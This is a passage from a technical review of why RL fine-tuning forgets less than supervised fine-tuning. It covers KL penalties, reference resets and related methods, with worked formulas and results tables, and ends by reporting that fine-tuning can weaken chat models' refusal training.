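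A good fit does not establish that KL causes forgetting, so they intervened on the labels. For each image, they calculated the "oracle" labels, which give perfect accuracy while staying as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 12 percent and each odd label 8 percent. Removing the odd labels and rescaling the rest gives each even label 20 percent, at a reverse KL of

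ln(1 / 0.6) = 0.51 nats

Answering 0 every time is equally accurate, but its reverse KL is ln(1 / 0.12) = 2.12 nats.

SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a network learns to give than on the algorithm used to train it. The oracle test is better causal evidence than the curve, because it changes the target without changing the method. However, nobody can calculate such labels for open-ended text, which has too many correct answers to list.

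### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's advantage through rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones. Let S be the set of correct answers and p0(S) their total probability under the original model. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q || p0) = KL(q || p0 restricted to S) + ln( 1 / p0(S) )

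where "restricted to S" means that the wrong answers have been removed and the rest rescaled. The last term is the same for every q. The first term is zero only when q equals the restricted distribution, which is exactly what rejection sampling produces. In reverse KL, rejection sampling therefore gives the nearest distribution with perfect accuracy.

RL with a reward of 0 or 1 does something similar in small steps. Each step samples answers from the current model and moves the model towards the correct ones. SFT on outside answers has no such bias towards nearby solutions.

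The earlier mathematics example, which has two correct answers, shows how much difference this can make. Each adapted distribution below is correct 93 percent of the time.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Nearest distribution | 83.7 | 9.3 | 7 | 1.90 |
| RL without a penalty | 92 | 1 | 7 | 1.96 |
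| SFT mostly on the rare answer | 1 | 92 | 7 | 3.96 |

*Probabilities in percent and KL in nats, for the worked example.*

RL favours the answer that was already common, so it does not find the distribution nearest to the original model. Its KL divergence is only 0.06 nats larger than necessary, compared with 2.06 nats for SFT on the rare answer.

The convergence theorem in *RL's Razor* is stronger because, under its assumptions, RL reaches the nearest solution exactly. The proof assumes that the possible models form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term, and that this family contains a perfect solution. It also assumes that each step fits the reweighted answers exactly, or with errors that have a finite sum over all steps.

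Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The assumptions are also in tension, because the proof requires every answer to have some probability, so if any answer is wrong, the model can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it. The worked example uses an exponential family, but it takes small gradient steps rather than complete fits, and it ends with a ratio of 92 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The theorem is best read as describing a tendency.

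Even the closest model that solves a new task can be far from the original in KL divergence. If the original model answers correctly once in a million attempts, any perfectly accurate model is at least ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats from it. Chen and colleagues found a related effect in a simulation with bell curves, where RL began to cause forgetting as the new behaviour moved further from anything the starting model produced.

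They also ran an experiment that seems to contradict the rejection-sampling argument. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and used them for SFT. Those answers come from the distribution closest to the original model among those that give only correct answers, yet the models forgot a great deal. After this training on MMLU questions, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks and had a forward KL of 39.3 from the original. After RL on the same questions, it lost 0.3 points and had a forward KL of 4.1.

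This is likely because five answers poorly represent a distribution over long texts. Repeated training on them makes those particular wordings more likely, even though many others were equally good. In two Qwen models, generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none, and new-task accuracy was comparable to or better than with SFT on a larger model's answers. Fully on-policy training may therefore be unnecessary if the samples are refreshed often enough.

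### What happens when the explicit penalty is removed

Chen and colleagues ran GRPO both with a KL penalty (weight 0.05) and without one. Learning and forgetting were similar either way, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They also tested REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm that does not compare each answer with the rest of its group. Models trained with REINFORCE forgot similarly little on two of three tasks, but they often learned less. On an arithmetic puzzle, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO.

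Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, tested the penalty over a longer sequence of tasks. They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on seven tasks in turn. They then measured its accuracy on all seven and on general benchmarks such as POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image.

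| Test | Original model | SFT | GRPO with penalty | GRPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, with reasoning | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE, with reasoning | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, answering directly | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

*Scores in percent, from Lai and colleagues.*

Removing the penalty made almost no difference on the seven tasks, but training became unstable on the last three and had to be restarted several times from earlier checkpoints. Lai and colleagues conclude that the penalty mainly stabilises training. It may do more than that, because without it the model's score on POPE, one of their general benchmarks, fell by 12.4 points when the model reasoned before answering. The score did not fall when the model answered directly, so the model could apparently still recognise objects.

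The comparison between SFT and RL is less controlled than the one between the two versions of GRPO. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high. It also learned some tasks better, scoring 62.2 percent on questions about pathology images, compared with 41.3 percent for GRPO. Some of RL's lower forgetting could be due to smaller changes to the model.

Lai and colleagues' own explanation is that RL updates selectively. Because GRPO's scores are relative, a question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong causes no reward-driven change. SFT keeps pushing the model towards the supplied answer even when the question is far beyond the model's ability. This explanation is plausible, but their follow-up gives it little support, because average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points when they removed the questions the model could not answer.

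### Weaker and negative correlations

Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across two small models, three tasks and three training methods. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They call the correlation moderate and consider the relationship not fully understood.

The overall correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks whose KL values differ greatly. After training on the arithmetic puzzle, the values ranged from 35 to 1,255, compared with 0.4 to 61 for the other two tasks. A Qwen model trained with GRPO on the puzzle had a KL of 34.9 and lost only 0.9 points. The same model had a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own MMLU answers, but lost 14.0 points. When calculated separately from the published figures, the correlations are 0.75 for instruction-following, 0.90 for MMLU and 0.90 for the puzzle.

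Those higher correlations were each calculated from only six models and mostly reflect the gap between RL and SFT. When the two kinds of SFT were compared, one on the model's own answers and one on a larger model's, the version with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six cases.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found even more mixed results in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained chat models on documents rather than questions and answers, using either 5,000 invented news passages or about 3,200 biomedical texts. They then correlated KL per token on the training text with declines in instruction-following and mathematics.

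| Training text and model | Instruction-following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| News, Llama 8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| News, Qwen 7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical, Llama 8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical, Qwen 7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

*Correlation between KL and forgetting, from Padmanabhan and colleagues.*

A negative correlation means that models further from the original forgot less. Each of the eight correlations comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and none does. Biomedical training also caused less forgetting in general, which left less variation for any measure to predict. These results cast doubt on a universal law that models further from the original forget more, but they do not establish that such models forget less.

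The more an ability had improved when developers turned the pretrained model into a chatbot, the more it declined under plain fine-tuning on documents. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. A single KL value for the new task does not indicate which abilities are fragile.

### When on-policy training forgets

RL reduces forgetting but may not eliminate it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests were too easy because some used datasets years older than the model, which may already have seen similar material. They assembled five recent tasks with images, covering medicine, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts, and trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on them one after another.

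| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

*Averages over five tasks in percent, from Luo and colleagues. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers.*

RL still caused less forgetting than SFT, but average accuracy fell by 11 points under GRPO and 14 under GSPO. Luo and colleagues conclude that GRPO's KL penalty does not reliably help, because its effect on final accuracy varied between model sizes. In this model, however, the penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points while lowering initial learning by 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's retention partly to an explicit KL penalty, although the RL runs on language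 models in that paper had none.

Their own method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It needs no old data. They justify it as an approximation to a Fisher-weighted penalty, assuming that a task depends on the weights that moved a lot while the model learned it. The results support this choice of weights, since protecting a random set of the same size gave a final accuracy of only 56.2 percent. The results fit the derivation less well, because a Fisher approximation leads to a squared penalty, but squaring the changes gave 57.4 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for absolute changes.

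Self-distillation also uses on-policy samples. The model answers a prompt, and a copy given extra information, such as a worked solution, assigns probabilities to each token of that answer. The model, which doesn't have the extra information, then learns to match the copy's probabilities. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the extra information is a demonstration of the task. Its developers reported that SDFT teaches new skills while preserving old ones.

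*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for SDPO, a related method in which the teacher is a copy of the model that sees feedback or solutions. The study trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, SDPO learned mathematics and science faster than GRPO, reaching 56.4 percent on competition mathematics against GRPO's 44.7. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 percent, close to the original model's 32.7, and its tool-use score to 9.9 percent, far below the original 48.9. When the teacher instead moved 5 percent of the way towards the student at each update, the model collapsed during the third task. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

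Wang and colleagues explain this with an identity similar to the one for rejection sampling. At a given success rate, a model's reverse KL from the original exceeds the minimum by exactly its KL from the solution nearest the original. Self-distillation pulls each token towards the teacher, which may give more probability to one line of reasoning or format than to others that would also succeed. This adds distance without improving accuracy. Their measurements show that SDPO changes the weights and the content of answers more than GRPO does, but these measurements test the identity only indirectly.

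### What the mixture theory assumes

Chen and colleagues argue that RL forgets less than SFT because it minimises a reverse KL divergence from its target, whereas SFT minimises a forward one. In their simulation with two separate groups of outputs, minimising the reverse divergence moved one group to the new task and left the other almost intact. But when the model could represent only one group, minimising the reverse divergence caused slightly more forgetting than minimising the forward one.

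Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan build a theory on the two-group picture, in which SFT on new data alone drives the old group's share, β, to zero. Their RL objective instead minimises the reverse KL from a target that contains a share α of old behaviour. If the groups do not overlap and both are otherwise correct, the loss is

β × ln(β/α) + (1 − β) × ln( (1 − β) / (1 − α) )

This is zero at β = α and positive everywhere else. With α at 0.5, it rises to 0.37 nats if the old share falls to 0.1, so training pushes the share back up.

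This comparison changes the target as well as the direction of KL, because the SFT target contains only new behaviour and the RL target also contains the old. Forward KL to the mixed target has the same optimum, β = α. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan themselves show that replacing a fraction λ of the SFT data with old examples makes the optimal old share λ. In their model, then, including the old behaviour in the target prevents it from disappearing, whichever direction of KL is used.

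They also ask whether the old group's own outputs would drift. If the groups are bell curves of equal width, the pressure to drift shrinks with exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between them in standard deviations. If the groups also have equal shares, the chance of attributing an old output to the new group is at most 7 percent at δ = 4 and 0.02 percent at δ = 8. This is only partly reassuring, because each group in the model has its own parameters, while old and new behaviour in a real network share them.

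Replay is still useful when the target already includes old behaviour. If old behaviour makes up 1 percent of the target, a batch of 64 sampled answers has a 53 percent chance of containing none. Giving each answer a 10 percent chance of being drawn from old data instead lowers that figure to 0.06 percent. Reweighting the samples keeps the average gradient the same.

For SDFT, the theory implies that the old share survives if the demonstrations influence the teacher strongly enough. This result depends on the teacher, so it does not conflict with SDPO's failures.

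### Why a good predictor can be a poor penalty

A quantity can predict forgetting well even if penalising it is of little use. In the earlier two-weight model, whenever plain training stops, the old output has changed by half as much as the new one. The change in the new output therefore predicts forgetting with an R² of 1, but penalising that change reduces forgetting only by reducing learning. The correlation exists because the same weight changes affect both outputs.

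The direction of the KL divergence explains little of why KL predicts forgetting better than a KL penalty prevents it. In the digit experiment, forward KL predicted forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, with R² values of 0.96 and 0.93. Shi and colleagues penalised forward KL, and most of the forgetting remained when they computed the penalty on the new answers.

The choice of inputs matters far more. The same penalty prevented most of the forgetting when Shi and colleagues computed it on the original model's answers to general instructions. Luo and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If K is the average forward KL per token on old prompts, using answers written by the old model, then

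change in average reward on the old task ≤ B × √( H × K / 2 )

where B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total KL (H × K) of 0.02 nats, the old task's average reward can fall by at most 0.1. No similar guarantee follows from KL on new prompts unless the two sets of prompts are sufficiently alike.

Forgetting also depends on whose answers the model trains on, but on-policy sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for low forgetting. SDPO trains on the model's own answers and still causes forgetting. In the digit experiment, SFT on fixed oracle labels caused less forgetting than RL.

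Padmanabhan and colleagues provide a second example of good retention without on-policy samples. In their method, DiSC, the frozen original model predicts a sentence after reading the earlier part of a document, and the adapted model learns to make the same predictions without seeing that earlier part. On the news passages, DiSC raised a Qwen model's score on questions about the new facts from 15.5 to 44.2 percent, while its instruction-following score fell only from 80.7 to 77.7. Plain fine-tuning gave 40.9 percent on the new facts and lowered instruction-following to 65.8.

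The oracle labels and DiSC both replace the target with one derived from the original model's predictions. An ordinary penalty keeps the distant target and pulls against it, which can lower accuracy and still leave the network much further from the original than necessary. In the digit example, if every even digit is labelled 0 and the KL penalty has ρ = 0.25, the blended target puts 78 percent on label 0, 3 percent on each other even label and 2 percent on each odd one. It is right 90 percent of the time, at a reverse KL of 1.16 nats. The nearest distribution with the same accuracy puts 18 percent on each even label, and its reverse KL is only 0.23 nats.

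This also helps explain why removing the penalty from RL often changes so little. RL already tends towards solutions near the original model, so a penalty has less unnecessary movement to remove. SFT on fixed answers can cause much more unnecessary movement. This may have happened in the writing tasks of Riemer and colleagues, where a penalty on the new data worked well.

The evidence that KL change and forgetting share a cause is less direct. Shenfeld and colleagues compared individual training steps in the digit experiment with the direction that would most increase errors on clothing. Steps that caused a larger KL change on digits also pointed more in that direction. This suggests that the same updates cause both effects, but Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

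A stronger test would compare models that moved equally far on the new task but by different amounts on old ones. The comparison between GSPO and CPO comes close. Both learned the new tasks about equally well, with accuracies of 70.1 and 69.7 percent, but CPO had a much lower KL on old prompts and finished 11 points higher. If their KL on the new tasks was also similar, it would have wrongly predicted equal forgetting.

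## How much new learning the penalty gives up

A KL penalty can lower performance on the new task even when training works perfectly, because the model that scores best under the penalised objective is not the one that does best at the task. If every answer is either right or wrong, the size of this drop depends only on the penalty weight and the original model's success rate.

### The cost at the optimum

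Let q be the original model's total probability of answering a prompt correctly, and z the adapted model's. The three-part split of forward KL in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* is then

KL(p0 || p) = KL(q || z) + q × C + (1 − q) × W

KL(q || z) is the KL divergence when "correct" and "wrong" are the only two outcomes. C is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over correct answers, and W is the same for wrong answers. Reverse KL splits in the same way, with z and 1 − z as the weights and the models in the opposite order.

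In the earlier mathematics example, RL without a penalty cut wrong answers from 90 to 7 percent, and all of the gain went to the common correct answer. Of the 2.09 nats of forward KL, 2.08 come from the rise in total correctness and 0.01 from the distortion among correct answers. A penalty on the full divergence would therefore almost entirely penalise the improvement in correctness.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Keeping the original proportions within each group makes C and W zero and costs no reward, so the best model does that, and only z remains to be chosen. Setting the slope of z − β × KL to zero gives

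reverse KL: z / (1 − z) = e^(1/β) × q / (1 − q)

forward KL: z = ( 1 − β + √( (1 − β)² + 4βq ) ) / 2

The first line is the closed-form optimum for KL-penalised RL, written as odds.

| Original success rate | β | Best success rate, reverse KL | Best success rate, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2.2% | 90% |
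| One in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 95% |

*Success rates at the optimum, calculated from the two formulas.*

With a reverse KL penalty, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This penalty prevents a lot of learning if β is around 0.5 or more, or if the original model's success rate, q, is below about e^(−1/β). The result with a forward KL penalty depends much less on q, and when β is small, wrong answers keep a probability of roughly β × (1 − q).

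In the one-in-a-million case, the main obstacle is that a run sampling 16 answers per prompt would hardly ever produce a success to reinforce, with or without a penalty.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common penalty weight in RL with checkable answers. At that weight, the optimum under a reverse KL penalty has 72 billion times the original model's odds of success. If the original model succeeds often enough for RL to learn anything, the optimum is therefore close to perfect, and a noticeable loss must have some other cause, such as slow training or a badly estimated penalty. The formulas also assume that the reward and penalty apply to the same prompts, so they cannot explain a loss on the new task when the penalty covers only old prompts.

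### Mathematics first, then chat

Correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), the same paper's own penalty, applies only to C. Each update raises the probability of correct answers stored from the original model and lowers the probability of correct answers sampled from the current one. The two effects cancel once the current model produces the different correct answers in the same proportions as the original.

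A small simulation tested CoKL with the reward and penalty applied to the same inputs. The model chose among 200 actions, 12 of them correct, and initially succeeded about 10 percent of the time. Among runs that ended with a success rate near 96 percent, CoKL kept more of the 12 correct actions in use than the other penalties did. By the formulas, raising the success rate from 10 to 96 percent requires a β of at most 0.19 under reverse KL and 0.045 under forward KL, so the same β can constrain the model much more under forward KL.

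The language-model experiments used a different setup, in which three Qwen3 models were trained first on mathematics and then on chat, with a reward model scoring the chat answers. During chat training, each model's mathematics-trained version served as the original, and the penalties applied only to prompts from the mathematics training set.

| Penalty during chat training | 0.6B: maths | 0.6B: chat | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: chat | 4B: maths | 4B: chat |
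|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Reverse KL, correct answers only | 24.8 | 63.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 56.8 | 43.1 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
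| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

*Results for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Maths is average accuracy in percent on three tests. Chat is the average reward-model score, which has no fixed scale.*

In the smallest model, full forward KL prevented three quarters of the forgetting and gave up 7 percent of the gain in chat. It gave up about 2 percent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and nothing in the largest. CoKL retained about as much mathematics as the two forward penalties and matched or beat the unpenalised model's chat score at every size. Its chat advantage over the forward KL penalty applied to correct answers shrank from 5.1 points in the smallest model to 0.2 in the largest, which is too small a difference to mean much.

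The theoretical gap cannot explain the chat points lost under full KL, because no penalty was applied to the chat prompts. The loss must have come through the shared weights. In another test that supports this, CoKL had an extra term that pushed mathematics accuracy back up whenever it fell below the original level. The term did not consistently improve retention, and it reduced the gain in chat by 2 to 8 percent of what the unpenalised run achieved.

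In the largest model, full reverse KL did worse than no penalty on both tasks, which looks more like failed training than a consequence of staying close to the original model. Each penalty's weight was chosen on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and used at all three sizes. For reverse KL, the best of the three weights tried was the smallest, 0.001, so an even smaller one might have worked better. For forward KL, the best was 1. CoKL showed the expected trade-off across weights of 0.1, 1 and 10, with the largest limiting how much the model learned about chat and the smallest allowing it to forget more mathematics.

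A lower chat score also does not necessarily mean worse chat. When GPT-5.6 Sol rated answers without seeing the reward scores, it chose the same answer as the reward model in 75 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. Some of the reward lost under the penalties may therefore not have reflected quality.

The penalties also slow training. The first step of the smallest model took 205 seconds without a penalty and 293 to 323 seconds with one, partly because the mathematics answers were long.

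### Why many reasoning models train without it

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is an influential recipe for training a model to reason at length. It drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, not from a learned reward model.

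This explains why a penalty might hinder learning, but it does not show that removing one helps. The recipe scored 50 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30 percent for ordinary GRPO. The paper reports the score after adding each of five techniques in turn, but removing the penalty is not one of them.

Long answers increase the penalty. If a model drifts by 0.1 nats per token over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, the divergence for the whole answer is 1,000 nats. At β = 0.001 that gives a penalty of 1, as large as the reward for a correct answer. The optimum requires only enough movement to make correct answers common, usually a few nats, but training moves the model further than necessary. Much of the drift may be in style and length, which also add to the penalty.

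Other open training reports also describe removing the penalty. *MiMo* (2025), on a reasoning model from Xiaomi, says that doing so "unleashes the full potential" of the model without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports neither over-optimisation nor instability as a result. Neither statement addresses what the models forgot.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* is less categorical, reporting that different subjects benefit from different penalty strengths. Its training also combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage to avoid the forgetting that separate stages cause. A developer who keeps the old tasks in the training mix has less need of a penalty to protect them, so their experience is weak evidence about adapting a finished model to one narrow task.

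By 2026, researchers could leave the penalty out by default, without testing that choice. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets the weight to zero and cites earlier findings that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an objective with β = 0 doesn't refer to the original model and so allows catastrophic forgetting. In practice, the danger is smaller than the objective suggests, because a model trained by RL on its own answers tends to stay fairly close to the original even without the penalty.

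### Resetting the reference model

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers kept the penalty, with β = 0.0001, but changed the model it measures distance from. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. Their model could already write coherent chains of reasoning, so it had more worth preserving.

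They also wanted to prevent entropy collapse, in which a model concentrates its probability on a few outputs early in training and stops exploring. Without a penalty, entropy fell sharply and stayed low. The small penalty slowed the fall, but so did two methods that do not use the original model. One was DAPO's change to the limits on each update, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The final recipe combined this change with the penalty.

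As training went on, the penalty began to dominate the loss and updates shrank. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained and cleared the optimiser's stored state. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method, uses the same kind of reset. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to cover ProRL), the method addresses a stall that occurs after a few hundred steps with a fixed reference.

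It is odd that such a small penalty could stall training. At β = 0.0001, a drift of 0.1 nats per token over 8,000 tokens adds a penalty of only 0.08. The estimator may be responsible. The NVIDIA report uses k3, which, according to the survey, adds β × (p0/p − 1) to each token's weight in the update when it is used in the loss. For a token that is 100,000 times more likely under the reference model, this term is about 10, several times the usual contribution from the reward. Such tokens are rare, but a batch of several thousand long answers contains millions of tokens.

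Under reverse KL, each stage trained to its optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), so k stages with a reset between each give the same result as a single stage with weight β/k. In the one-in-a-million case with β = 0.1, the probability of a correct answer can reach at most 2.2 percent in the first stage, and one reset raises that limit to 99.8 percent. However, the new reference also lacks anything the model has forgotten by the time of the reset, and the penalty then helps to keep it forgotten.

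The NVIDIA experiments do not isolate the benefit of resetting. When the first run continued unchanged, its score on programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored progress. But every reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and some later stages added data, changed the reward or sampled more answers per prompt. The full training procedure raised average scores by 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles.

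Ackermann and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in RL from human feedback. They kept the reference fixed and divided β by the current stage number, which gives the same optimum as resetting if every stage converges. This did noticeably better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They attribute the difference to resets keeping the model near the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous stage, which a weaker pull towards the distant original does not do.

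### Relaxing the penalty where the original is unsure

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, varied the penalty from token to token. They taught an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used RL to extend this to eight digits. Most of the working stayed the same, but the model usually failed at a few "critical tokens" where it had to copy or process the extra digit. It tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and one such mistake made the final answer wrong.

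The original model was also less certain at these tokens than elsewhere. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the original's certainty:

certainty = (maximum entropy − entropy) / maximum entropy

Suppose there are 16 possible characters. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two of them, its certainty is 0.75. At a routine step, its certainty might be 0.99. Raising these values to the tenth power gives 0.06 and 0.90, so the penalty nearly disappears at the uncertain step but stays almost intact at the routine one.

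The model learned eight-digit addition much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Under the standard penalty, its probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens repeatedly rose and then fell back to its starting value. The weighted penalty's advantage held across a wide range of exponents.

Despite the title, the method keeps most of the penalty, and the experiment compared it with a standard penalty rather than with no penalty. The method would fail if the original model were confidently wrong, because the penalty would then be at full strength where the model needs to change. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address overconfidence, and that their model and task were far simpler than those in current use.

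### Slower learning or a lower final score

A penalised model that is behind after a fixed number of steps might catch up later or might already be near its limit. A simple case shows how the two are related. Suppose training adjusts only the log-odds of a correct answer, ℓ, which start at ℓ0, and follows the exact gradient with a reverse KL penalty. Then

speed with penalty = speed without penalty × ( 1 − β × (ℓ − ℓ0) )

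Going from 20 to 80 percent correct raises ℓ by 2.77. At 80 percent, learning is 28 percent slower than without the penalty if β = 0.1, and 0.3 percent slower if β = 0.001. Learning stops when ℓ has risen by 1/β, the optimum given by the earlier formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar pull, proportional to the distance in log-odds, for a penalty on only the total share of wrong answers.

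*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measured the delay directly, using small models and a deliberately extreme β of 1. With 70 runs for each of 13 training recipes, it counted how many more successful groups of sampled answers a run needed under each change to the recipe. The penalty alone raised that number, but when the recipe also divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, runs needed about as many successful groups as with neither change. This is probably because the division amplifies rare successes. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so dividing by it makes the reward signal about four times as strong relative to the penalty.

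Most other comparisons stop after a set number of updates, so they cannot show whether the penalty only slows learning or also limits how much the model can eventually learn. Shah and colleagues, for example, trained their Qwen model on mathematics for 250 steps. Over the range they tested, raising β lowered its scores even on science questions outside the training data, so a stronger penalty did not protect performance on untrained subjects. Citing earlier work, they add that regular resets can close the gap between penalised and unpenalised training.

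*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) shows that the amount of learning a penalty gives up can vary widely between tasks. It compared penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 with replaying correct solutions found during training, using a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. With the strongest penalty, the model solved 82.5 percent of problems in the PantryPlan task at least once in eight attempts, against 79.7 percent with replay, and its answers stayed much more varied. On the MathIR task, it solved 20.7 percent with the same penalty and 81.6 percent with replay.

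A low success rate in the original model could explain a gap of that size. At β = 0.3, the optimal model under the reverse KL penalty has 28 times the original model's odds of a correct answer. If the original model solved a problem once in a thousand attempts, the optimal model would have a 2.7 percent chance of solving it on each attempt, or about a 20 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight. More training would not help in that case. But all the runs had the same number of updates, so the low score could also reflect slow learning.

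In robot control and similar tasks, staying close to the original model often doesn't hurt performance. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) capped the KL divergence from a pretrained controller and varied the cap across ten groups of tasks. In most groups, loosening the cap left performance flat or made it worse, but one large puzzle required a looser cap.

For image generators, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) found that a weaker penalty for departing from the initial model made the reward rise faster, but a stronger one usually produced better-looking pictures.

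Some results that seem to favour the penalty come from experiments with a different reference model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards were sparse, and its errors increased during training. The KL term measured distance from the recent copy of the model that had generated the answers. It stabilised repeated updates on the same data, but it did not keep the models near an original, because they were trained from scratch.

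### When the cost is worth paying

For a task with checkable answers, the original model's success rate limits how large the penalty weight β can sensibly be. The table gives the largest β at which the optimum still gets 95 percent of answers correct.

| Original success rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.051 |
| One in a million | 0.060 | 0.050 |

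*Largest penalty weight that allows 95 percent correct, calculated from the formulas for the optimum.*

These limits are well above the weights in common use, but they assume unlimited training and count only the movement away from the original model that correctness requires. If the task also calls for a new format or much longer answers, the original model is less likely to produce a correct answer in that form, which lowers the limit for reverse KL. The weaker the original model is on the new task, the more the penalty restricts learning. A weak original also has little worth protecting on those prompts, so it makes more sense to apply the penalty to old prompts instead.

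The amount of new data matters mainly in supervised training. As in speaker adaptation, more data reduces the benefit of a penalty on the new examples, but it does not protect old abilities. A large, clean dataset is therefore a good reason to drop a penalty on the new examples, but not a penalty on old prompts.

Label quality matters in both kinds of training, because when the labels or rewards are wrong, some of what the penalty stops the model from learning is error. This fits the earlier results of Ackermann and colleagues in mathematics, where the KL penalty helped most when a language model was the judge and did not help when a fixed rule was used instead.

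## Keeping safety training through later fine-tuning

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, usually shortly before customers start adapting the models to their own tasks. Adaptation can weaken this ability, as it can any other. The loss is easy to miss because someone who adapts a model to summarise conversations will probably test its summaries but not its refusals.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on harmless conversation summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 23.4 percent of a set of dangerous requests, up from 1.5 percent. The same training barely changed Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose rate rose from 1.8 to 2.0 percent, so the effect depends on the model.

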